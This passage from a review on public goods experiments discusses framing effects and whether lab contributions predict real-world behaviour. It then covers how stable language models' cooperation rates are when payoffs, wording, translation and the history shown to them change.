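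This is good evidence that most of these people understood the payoffs, since they found the selfish optimum when it suited them. However, the screen showed them what each token was worth in either account, which most experiments do not do. Contributions outside the table averaged 4.3 tokens in the linear game, well below the averages in the earlier Zurich experiments. Clearer payoffs may have prevented some mistakes, although the British participants may also have expected less from each other.

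The 22 people who gave about 10 tokens in every row look more confused. Their choices hardly changed between games, and they averaged 201 seconds on the control questions, compared with about 115 for the matchers. Some may have been sharing their tokens equally on principle.

Inequality aversion doesn't fit the matchers well either. In the game with a selfish optimum of 7, a player will match full contributions only if β, her dislike of being ahead, is at least about 0.65. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α, her dislike of being behind, is at least as large. Such a player should give no more than 4 tokens when the others give nothing, because giving 7 would leave her further behind, but the typical matcher gave 7. The model can reproduce this only if people dislike being ahead but hardly mind being behind, which is the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. Goeree and colleagues also found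 that the model fitted their data only if people liked others to earn more than they did.

### The same payoffs in different words

If players care only about how much money each person ends up with, describing the same payoffs differently should not change how much they contribute. Andreoni (1994) tested this in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* with 80 students, who played ten rounds in reshuffled groups of five. Each student had 60 tokens per round, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.5.

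Half of the students read that each token they put in the group account would earn half a cent for every member. The other half read that each token they kept would reduce everyone else's earnings by half a cent. These students also automatically received 120 cents per round, the amount a player would get from the group account if the other four gave all 240 of their tokens. Any set of choices therefore led to the same earnings under both descriptions.

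| | Giving helps others | Keeping harms others |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution, round 1 | 48% | 28% |
| Mean contribution, round 10 | 21% | 1% |
| Mean contribution, all rounds | 34% | 16% |
| Students giving nothing, average round | 35% | 64% |

Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing good more than they enjoy avoiding harm. He also considered whether the second description made the incentives clearer. After ten rounds of practice, only one of the 80 students failed to identify the choices that would earn the most, but this is weaker evidence of what they understood in the first round. The second description also placed the personal returns side by side, one cent for keeping a token and half a cent for giving it, which may have drawn attention to the selfish choice.

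A later experiment, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, also measured people's values. The negative wording reduced giving mostly among people with individualistic values and had little effect on those with cooperative ones.

The name of a game can affect behaviour. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The name affected cooperation from the first round, and the effect was much larger than expected by people who tried to predict the players' choices. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

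*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews this experiment and ten others. The Community name raised cooperation by 34.6 percentage points in the 2004 experiment, which had 48 participants, and by 18.5 points in a later one with 448. Effects were generally weaker in public goods games, and some studies found small differences in the opposite direction. None of the experiments that compared a name with a neutral description found a difference significant at the 5% level.

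### Whether wording changes beliefs or preferences

Calling a game the "Community Game" might make a player want to cooperate, or it might make her expect her partner to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, separated these possibilities. People cooperated more in the Community Game than in the "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. The difference vanished when only one player could choose, and when one player moved after the other. If the name itself made people want to cooperate, it should have had some effect in those versions too.

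Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, found that labels did not affect sharing in the dictator game, where players don't need to guess what anyone else will do. This also suggests that labels affect cooperation mainly through people's expectations of each other.

The same name can raise expectations in one experiment and lower them in another. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected others to do and what players thought others expected of them. This is weaker evidence than results from experiments that remove the other player's choice, because people who have decided to give may then expect others to give too.

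The 2023 review also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name when they played ten rounds, but not in a single decision. The name also did not change how they responded to others' contributions in the strategy method. These results fit the belief explanation. However, a separate measure of social preferences predicted contributions best under the Community name, so wording may also affect how much people act on their preferences. Only two sessions used each name, and players met others from their own session repeatedly, so the ten-round result could partly reflect differences between sessions.

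### The norm-following account

On the norm-following account, people give what they think someone should give in such a situation. A player decides what the game resembles, perhaps a collection for a colleague or a deal between traders, and then follows the rule she associates with it, such as sharing equally or doing as the others do. Even an unlabeled game may remind her of something. As its title indicates, *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* found that the associations people bring to a public goods game affect them much as a label does.

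Fallucchi and colleagues express the rule of doing as others do in a formula. If the others give G on average and a player gives g, she maximises her earnings minus

ρ(G − g)² when g is below G,

where ρ measures how much she dislikes falling short. Giving more than G brings her no extra satisfaction. In the linear game, giving one token less than the others saves her 0.6 and costs her ρ, so she matches them exactly if ρ is above 0.6. In the game with a selfish optimum of 7, she gives 7 when the others give less, because she has no reason to go below her own best choice.

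The account differs from confusion because a norm follower may know exactly how much money she is giving up. It differs from altruism because she cares about doing her part, and not directly about what the others earn:

| Change to the game | Misreads the payoffs | Cares about others' earnings | Follows a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token helps others more, at the same cost | No consistent change | Gives more | No change, if the norm stays the same |
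| Different wording, same payoffs | Changes if the wording is clearer | No change | Changes if the wording suggests another norm |

Struwe, Blanco and Walker's results fit the last column well. People may have thought it reasonable to give about half, whether the MPCR was 0.4 or 0.8. The naming experiments also fit if people feel bound by a norm only when they expect others to follow it. That would explain why the game's name stopped mattering when only one player could choose.

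A fixed rule can't explain why the American students gave more when their tokens helped others more, or why the matchers in East Anglia stopped matching when it would have hurt everyone. Both groups could still have been following a norm if the norm was to do one's share when it does some good. But a norm that can depend on benefits, wording and expectations could fit almost any result, unless researchers identify it before they look at the contributions.

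Researchers could test the norm account by describing the game to a separate group and asking how appropriate each contribution would be. They could pay these people for choosing the most common answer, so that they report what they think others believe rather than their own opinion. If people rated giving about half as most appropriate at both marginal per capita returns (MPCRs), the norm account would predict the flat contributions that Struwe, Blanco and Walker found. It would predict an increase, which did not occur, if they rated giving much more as most appropriate at an MPCR of 0.8.

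## Do laboratory contributions predict behaviour outside the laboratory?

A game can be a poor guide to life outside the laboratory in two ways. People may cooperate more or less elsewhere than they do in the game, and the people who give the most in the game may not be the ones who cooperate the most elsewhere. Suppose that four people play the game and then make a similar choice in one of two real settings:

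| Person | Gives in the game | Gives in setting A | Gives in setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Carla | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| David | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Contributions in the game can predict who gives more outside the laboratory without predicting how much people give on average, and vice versa. For example, people might give only half as much outside the laboratory as in the game, but rank in exactly the same order. In another setting, the average might match exactly even though the correlation between what each person gives in the game and outside it is zero. Researchers test the average by comparing levels of cooperation inside and outside the laboratory, but to test the ranking they have to follow the same people from one to the other.

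### Why laboratory averages may mislead

Levitt and List (2007) make the best-known case for doubting that laboratory contributions predict behaviour outside the laboratory, in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* In their model, a person weighs the money she gains from an action against its moral cost, which depends on the harm to others, social norms, and how closely other people are watching.

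Giving all 20 tokens in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4 costs a player 12 tokens, or 60 cents if each token is worth 5 cents. If she would pay a dollar to avoid looking selfish in front of the experimenter, she gives everything. If nobody could see her choice and she would pay only 30 cents to avoid looking selfish, she would keep everything. She might also keep everything if each token were worth ten times as much, since giving would then cost her $6, although taking more money from the others might also bother her more.

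Scrutiny is probably the most important of Levitt and List's concerns, because people in a laboratory know that someone is recording what they do. Hoffman and colleagues (1994) had people divide $10 with a stranger in a dictator game. Under the usual conditions, 22 of 48 gave at least $3, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that two later studies cast doubt on this result.

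In a laboratory experiment by List (2006), sports-card dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to the dealers' own stalls at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, higher offers brought better cards only when buyers could have the quality checked and might come back. Dealers who cared about treating generous buyers well should have given them better cards even without those conditions.

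The evidence on stakes is mixed. When Carpenter and colleagues (2005) raised the amount in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% to 20% of the total but rose in dollars from $4 to $20. Another study found no clear difference between stakes of $10 and $40.

Participants also choose to take part, and Levitt and List suspect that volunteers are unusually keen to help a researcher. Some sellers who refused List's invitation to the laboratory later took part in the card-show experiment without knowing it. They were less generous there than the sellers who had accepted, but the difference was not significant. Other results point the opposite way. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting than students, and people who played a dictator game during a class gave more than people who had volunteered.

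Participants also interpret the game through their own experience. The Orma, a people in Kenya, saw the public goods game as similar to a harambee, a collection that households make for a new road or school, and gave generously. Their contributions may well be evidence of how they behave at a harambee, but an American student playing the same game has no such collection in mind.

People may be less generous in the laboratory than in some settings outside it. Levitt and List expect much more altruism among relatives and close friends than among the anonymous strangers in an experiment.

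### Comparing averages

Direct comparisons mostly find less cooperation outside the laboratory. Benz and Meier studied students in Zurich who could donate to two university funds each term. Those who had never donated gave 60% of their endowment to charity in the laboratory. Gneezy and colleagues (2004) found considerable cooperation in a laboratory dilemma but none when students from the same population faced a similar dilemma over a restaurant meal. They suggested that students in the laboratory may have been unfamiliar with the task and confused, which is close to the third view of contributions.

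Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, tested the dilemma at a commercial fishing pond, where groups of recreational fishers earned more if their members caught fewer fish. The fishers did not cooperate. Further experiments ruled out the type of participant and the laboratory setting as explanations and pointed to the activity itself. People who come to a pond to fish give up more than money by catching less, so the money at stake may have understated the sacrifice involved in cooperating.

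These comparisons are good evidence against using a laboratory contribution rate to forecast how much people will contribute outside the laboratory. If people give 50% of their tokens in a game, we shouldn't expect them to give up half of their catch.

### Camerer's reply

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) discusses a paper in which the experimental economist Colin Camerer answered these criticisms. He argued that the differences between laboratory and field affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest. He also argued that experimenters can remove most of these differences when they need to, but that participants will still know someone is watching. He saw no evidence that experiments designed to resemble a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there.

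Camerer also argued that many experiments don't need to predict behaviour in any particular place. He thought this was necessary for forecasting the effect of a policy, but not for finding general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree about general principles, arguing that these should also hold outside the laboratory.

They think the dispute has focused too much on the size of effects. Punishment more than doubled contributions in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. In a village where neighbours already watch each other, it might raise them only from 70% to 75%. The laboratory result would then greatly overstate the effect but correctly predict that punishment helps. The predicted direction would be wrong only if something in the village reversed the effect, such as retaliation against people who punish.

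Kessler and Vesterlund use a framework by Falk and Heckman to explain why the direction of a laboratory effect is easier to generalise than its size. Contributions depend on the factor an experimenter changes and on many others that she holds fixed. To apply the size of her result elsewhere, she has to assume that the factor's effect doesn't depend on the others and that equal changes in the factor have equal effects. To apply the direction, she only has to assume that increasing the factor always moves contributions the same way.

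Levitt and List largely accept this. In another 2007 paper, they wrote that the direction of laboratory findings probably carries over even where the size does not. But some effects have no consistent direction even inside the laboratory, so they give little guidance about behaviour outside it. Levitt and List cite a review by Andreoni and Croson of 15 studies that compared fixed groups with reshuffled ones. Six found more cooperation in fixed groups, five found more in reshuffled groups, and four found no difference.

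In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that researchers would need more field experiments connecting the laboratory to the settings of interest before drawing strong conclusions.

### Do the same people cooperate in both places?

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from people who share a natural resource. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups of forest users in the Bale region of Ethiopia, using a public goods game to identify the conditional cooperators in each group. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better and spent more time on patrols to monitor forest use.

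Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) had 114 people who fished a lake in northeastern Brazil play a public goods game. They also measured the holes in the fishers' shrimp traps and the mesh of their nets. Small holes catch young animals before they can grow and breed, which leaves less for everyone. Fishers who contributed more in the game used traps and nets with larger holes.

In both places, people played a game about a problem they faced at work. This may explain why the game predicted their behaviour, but it also means that their experience at work could have shaped how they played. People who use a well-run forest, for example, might learn that cooperation benefits them and then cooperate in the game.

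Other studies found little or no relationship between laboratory contributions and behaviour outside the laboratory. Laury and Taylor (2008) compared the choices of students at Georgia State University in a public goods game with their contributions to a local organization that plants trees. Only some measures from the game were related to giving, and an estimate of each student's altruism was barely correlated with what the student gave. Voors and colleagues (2012) compared the contributions of 453 villagers in Sierra Leone with a measure of their support for a village project fund, and found no relationship.

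*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists the earlier studies that compare behaviour in games with behaviour or attitudes elsewhere. Fourteen of them used a public goods game. Six found a relationship, six found none, and two had mixed results. The studies that found a relationship had between 20 and 190 participants. In the largest, residents of a low-income neighbourhood of Dallas played the game and also donated to local charities. Five of the six studies that found no relationship had between 188 and 3,109 participants.

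Journals tend to publish positive results, which would produce this pattern. A study of 20 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so any significant estimate it reports is probably too high. But the studies also differed in the behaviour they were designed to predict. Some of the large ones measured repayment of small loans or attendance at meetings of local organizations, which depend on much besides willingness to cooperate with strangers.

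### Seven games and five requests for help

Most of these studies compared one game with one kind of behaviour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez instead ran seven games and created five situations outside the laboratory, with 363 participants in London. Each participant came on three days in the same week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played each game once, including a public goods game in which each member of a group of four had £10 and the MPCR was 0.5.

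On the third day they did an unrelated task, received £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, each met a research assistant with one of five requests:

| Request | People | Agreed or gave something | Correlation with contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes | 50 | 88% | 0.14 |
| Lend a phone | 44 | 70% | −0.04 |
| Donate to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.03 |
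| Donate to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.02 |
| Donate to the laboratory | 48 | 50% | −0.08 |

None of the correlations in the table was significant. Across all the games, one of 48 correlations with behaviour outside the laboratory was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

The individual comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests. With 44 to 73 people in each, the experimenters could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 or more. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, so there was very little variation in behaviour to predict. The better test combines the 180 people whom the assistants asked for money. Their donations had a correlation of −0.02 with their contributions in the public goods game, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.13.

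People who gave more in the public goods game also gave more in the dictator game, with a correlation of 0.36, so their contributions were not just noise. But those contributions were barely related to whether someone put a coin in a charity bucket two or three days later.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did not try to match each request to a particular game, because they thought a game without context could not have an exact counterpart outside the laboratory. Lending a phone, for example, is a favour to one person, and its value doesn't depend on whether anyone else cooperates. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the findings about forests and fishing nets.

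The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*, added a meta-analysis of earlier work. About 40% of the correlations were significant, and the average was 0.14. If two people gave different amounts in the game, a correlation that low means that the one who gave more will also be more helpful outside the laboratory about 54% of the time.

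### Cooperation and friendship in school

The situations in London lasted a few minutes. In *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship*, Samu, Piras and colleagues (2025) studied relationships over about six months among 420 pupils aged around ten in northern Italy. The children played a public goods game, a dictator game and a trust game with anonymous classmates. They also rated every classmate as a friend or otherwise, once around the time of the games and again the following May.

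Because the games were anonymous, contributions could predict friendships only if they reflected how a child behaved in class. Generous children did not receive more friendship nominations than others, and children did not tend to befriend classmates who had made similar choices. But children were more likely to reject classmates whose offers in the dictator game differed from their own, mostly by saying they would not sit next to them.

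The prizes make the public goods result hard to interpret. The third of each class with the most tokens won two cinema tickets each, the next third won one each, and the rest won none. Four children who all contributed could move up the ranking together, but only by pushing other classmates down. A child who wanted everyone to do well could not bring this about, so her contribution may not have measured the kind of cooperation that makes someone a good friend.

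### Making the game more like the situation

If laboratory games predict poorly because they lack context, a game that resembles a real situation should better predict behaviour in that situation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*) tested this with four versions of the dictator game at a university in Barcelona. A few days after playing, participants received €15 for taking part. As they crossed a square on campus, a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity.

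| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a different charity | About 0.18 |
| Share €5 earned by typing with that charity | About 0.58 |
| Give earned money to a collector at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

Naming a charity in the game did not raise the correlation between giving there and giving in the square. People gave more to a named charity in the game, but those who later gave nothing in the square had given it an average of €1.96. The correlation rose only when participants had to earn the money first. People may treat money that an experimenter has just handed them as something to share. This would also be a problem for public goods experiments, which nearly always start by giving participants tokens.

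The high correlation held only for an act very similar to the game. The added features did not improve predictions of whether the same people followed a link about volunteering a few weeks later. The last version of the game closely resembled the request in the square, so the correlation shows that people respond consistently to collection buckets but is little evidence of a general tendency to be generous. The result supports Camerer's claim that experimenters can build a game to predict a particular behaviour, but the standard public goods game is not designed that way.

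### How much of the gap is measurement error?

A single contribution is a noisy measure of how cooperative someone is, and so is a single act outside the laboratory. A player might give 8 tokens today and 12 next week for no particular reason, and someone who usually helps may be late for a train when a stranger asks to borrow her phone. This noise makes any real relationship between contributions and outside behaviour look weaker than it is.

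The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between people that is stable and not due to chance. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose the underlying tendencies to cooperate in the game and outside it correlate at 0.5, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. A researcher will then observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27. She might conclude that the game barely predicts behaviour outside it, even though the correlation is low largely because she measured each person only once.

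She can reduce the noise by averaging several measurements. If a single measurement has reliability ρ, the average of k similar ones has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). In the example, this gives:

| Measurements of each kind | Reliability in the game | Reliability outside | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

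The London questionnaire adds up answers about 20 kinds of help. Contributions in the public goods game correlated at 0.14 with the total score, which was statistically significant. Four game decisions combined explained 6% of the variance in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, so combining measurements helped only a little. Pooling the three requests for money did not make anyone's donation a more reliable measure, because each participant had received only one request.

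Even allowing for measurement error, the true relationship in the London data is probably not strong. A measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Donations in Barcelona had a correlation of 0.65 with the most realistic game, so their reliability must have been at least about 0.42. By the same reasoning, if the public goods game and the dictator game in London were equally reliable, their correlation of 0.36 implies a reliability of at least 0.36 for each. If the London donations were as reliable as those in Barcelona, even the top of the confidence interval, 0.13, corresponds to a true correlation of at most about a third.

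Averaging removes only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. A player who always misreads the payoffs in the same way may give everything in every game. Her contributions will be reliable, but they won't show how generous she is. If many contributions are mistakes of this kind, the game will predict behaviour outside the laboratory poorly, however often people play it.

Researchers could test whether confusion hides a real relationship between contributions and helpfulness by having the same people play with humans and with computers, then observing them outside the laboratory. If it does, contributions to people should predict helpfulness better among players who gave nothing to the computers. The study would need several hundred participants, because most people in Lausanne gave to computers.

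The correction also doesn't help anyone predict a single decision. If the underlying correlation is 0.5 but the observed one is 0.27, an employer who uses one game to predict one choice by one applicant can predict it only as accurately as the 0.27 correlation allows.

### Which uses depend on predicting individuals

Most public goods experiments compare conditions, such as groups that can punish with groups that can't. Experimenters assign people to the conditions at random, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the highest contributors are also the most helpful people outside the laboratory. An experimenter who wants to recommend punishment there needs only the direction of the effect to carry over, but she also needs its size to carry over if she wants to say whether punishment would be worth the cost.

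Researchers who compare villages or countries rely on group averages, which can be more accurate than individual scores because the errors of many people partly cancel out. Average contributions might therefore distinguish well-run forests from badly run ones in Ethiopia, even if individual contributions are a poor guide to which villagers will turn up for a patrol. Averages can also mislead if people in different places understand the game differently or expect different things of strangers.

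Individual prediction matters when a researcher treats a person's contribution as a measure of character. Someone who reports from one game that religious people or economics students are more or less cooperative assumes that the game measures a tendency they also show elsewhere. So does anyone who uses the game to choose employees or tenants, or uses a language model's contributions to predict how well it will work in a team. For people, an average correlation of 0.14 is too low to support such choices. A researcher who wants to know who will look after a shared forest would do better to observe people in the forest or build a game that closely resembles the work.

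## How stable the cooperation rates of language models are

Researchers now run these games with language models, the programs behind chatbots. They describe the game in a written prompt, ask the model for a choice, and record the option given in its reply. They repeat this many times and average the choices to get a cooperation rate.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) built each prompt from three parts. The first gives the rules, for example that there will be ten rounds and that both players get 3 points if both choose Option J and 1 point if both choose Option F. The second lists the moves so far, and the third asks for the next choice. Affonso randomized the option letters for each game so that a model's bias toward one letter would not be mistaken for cooperation.

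Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of a model play a public goods game together. Each copy could contribute 10 units or nothing, and the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) was 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97.

Experiments with people use money as an incentive, but models are not paid, so the prompt usually tells them to maximise their points. The experimenter also chooses the payoffs, the wording, the partner, how much of the history to show, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among likely next words. At a low temperature, repeated runs of one prompt give similar answers, so a hundred runs are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. With a narrow margin of error, the experimenter knows the cooperation rate precisely for that prompt, but not whether another prompt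 would give a similar rate.

Early studies found that models did not simply play the selfish strategy. Mei and colleagues (2024) used classic games as a kind of Turing test of whether chatbots behave like people. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Memory Curse* that Akata and colleagues (2025) found models could cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. Gao and Raffo (2026) report in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* that Fontana and colleagues (2025) found some models cooperated more than people do.

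### The spread across models

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in April 2026. Their cooperation rates ran from 1.5% to 71.5%:

| Model | Developer | Cooperation rate | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four larger Claude models | Anthropic | 69.0–71.5% | Fixed strategies |
| Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.3% and 39.8% | Fixed strategies and other models |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% | Fixed strategies and other models |
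| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% | Fixed strategies and other models |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4% | Fixed strategies |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% | Fixed strategies and other models |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 6.3% | Fixed strategies and other models |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | Fixed strategies and other models |

The last column matters because many models respond to what their partner does. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest rate, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. These figures imply that it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds if its partners cooperated in 90% of them, but in about 13% if its partners cooperated in only 10%. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate in 1–2% of rounds either way. Opus is clearly more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano, but the size of the gap depends on the partners the experimenter picked. Different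 partners may also explain part of the 30-point gap between the larger Claude models and Haiku.

The rates also combine results from ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games, but one is the El Farol bar game, in which each player wants to go to a bar only if it is not too crowded. Staying at home in that game is not obviously cooperation in the sense used for the other games.

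Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of a model's cooperation. This holds for the larger Claude models, but cooperation rates among OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Across successive versions, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became more so. These shifts are too irregular to predict how cooperative the models released since then will be.

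Two models with similar cooperation rates can behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% of its choices overall and in more than half in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. If Gemini 3 Pro defects whenever no rounds remain, it might not cooperate in a one-shot game.

### Comparisons with people

Affonso compares the models with two human averages from meta-analyses: a cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and a mean contribution of 37.7% in linear public goods games. Some models are far above these averages and others far below. But most of the games the models played had ten rounds, and human rates also vary widely with the payoffs and the chance of another round. A model may therefore exceed the human average only because people would also have cooperated more in the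 game it played.

It is better to give models and people the same game. Gao and Raffo did this in October 2026 with five small open models, which anyone can download and run. They copied the payoffs from an experiment in which people played 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with changing partners:

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
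| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed as when they kept the same partner, as one would expect if they were trying to keep a profitable relationship going. Qwen cooperated equally often in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. Phi's rate of 28.0% in one condition is close to the human rate in the other. A reader who compared only single averages would have missed these differences.

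The evidence is weak, though. Gao and Raffo do not state how many times they ran each game, and they report no significance tests. In the condition with changing partners, the model was told that its opponent would change, but it played against an agent with no memory. The prompt also told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Other models, or the same models without that sentence, might have matched the human pattern more or less closely.

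### Multiplying every payoff

If a cooperation rate describes the model, it should stay about the same under changes that don't alter the dilemma. The clearest example is multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. This preserves the dominant strategy and the ratios between gains and losses, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to choose differently. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, people's cooperation did not change significantly when payoffs were scaled this way.

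Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tried this with five models. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, and the prompt told it to minimise its total penalty. In the basic version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. A lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. The experimenters multiplied these numbers by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000:

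| Model | Lowest rate at any scale | Highest rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Each rate averages 4,000 choices, and chance would very rarely produce ranges this wide. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were small fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes, so the choice of units could make it the least or the most cooperative of the five models. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average across all five varied less than most of the individual rates. Most of the changes occurred at or below the basic scale, possibly because such small payoffs are rare in the text models learn from, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

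Each copy's prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and the rates above are averages over both versions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when called selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated about 21 and 22 percentage points more when called cooperative, while Qwen still cooperated 68 percentage points more when called selfish.

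Models could produce this reversal by mistaking the penalties for rewards. Option B, which the experimenters count as cooperation, would then become the defecting option. It would earn a model more whatever its partner does, so a model told to be selfish should pick it. Huynh and colleagues, from the same research group, ranked the same numbers as if they were rewards, yet still counted Option B as cooperation. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the intended game, but point out that this does not show that the models understood the game.

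An experimenter could test the misreading explanation by stating the same game in rewards instead of penalties. Subtracting each penalty from 10 gives 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If Qwen then cooperated more when told to be cooperative, its original cooperation rate would have measured nearly the opposite of what it seemed to. Misreading alone would not explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only at the smallest scales.

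### Translating the prompt

Han and colleagues ran the whole experiment in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For every model, changing the payoff scale moved cooperation about twice as much in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. English was the most sensitive language for four of the five models. No single language produced the most cooperation in every model.

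These differences are not purely effects of language. The Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, an error that Han and colleagues kept to match earlier work. A model that followed this instruction literally might treat a penalty of 10 as the best result. Even without such errors, researchers can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of one translator's wording if they use a single translation. Testing several independent translations into each language would show whether cooperation rates differ as much between two Arabic versions as between an Arabic version and a French one.

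### Wording and format

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, kept the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0 and changed the text around them. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, and the experimenters ran each version 30 times. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
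|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

The short persona described a player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as ordinary prose and in 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. The two versions are not quite identical, because the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, but few researchers would expect the choice between prose and bullets to change cooperation this much.

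Part of this gap came from the partner's behavior. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies, the same change in layout moved its cooperation by an average of only 27 points. When two copies are both given the list, each defection can give the other copy a reason to defect. Interaction between copies also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek.

Studies can report similar cooperation rates for a model even when its rate is unstable. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time in Affonso's games and 37–45% of the time in those of Han and colleagues. But its rate differed by 77.7 points between two layouts, so it must have been at least 77.7% with one and at most 22.3% with the other.

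The wording test compared three descriptions of the game. The first named the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The second described the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. The third presented the game as a choice about risk. The 19-point effect on GPT-5.2 is about as large as the effect of the names "Community" and "Wall Street" in the larger of the two human experiments that used them. However, the risk version described cooperation as "safer", although a cooperator can end up with 0 and a defector always gets at least 1. Some of the difference may therefore come from this false statement about the game.

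### How much history the model sees

Liu, Li and colleagues had seven open models play copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that each round would lead to another with a high probability, such as 99%, and varied how many past rounds the prompt included, from none to 80.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the model saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80. In the public goods game, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate fell from 82.6% to 45.8%. The other ten combinations stayed at 95% or more at every history length. The individual figures are rough because each version was run only three times and results varied a good deal between runs when the history was long.

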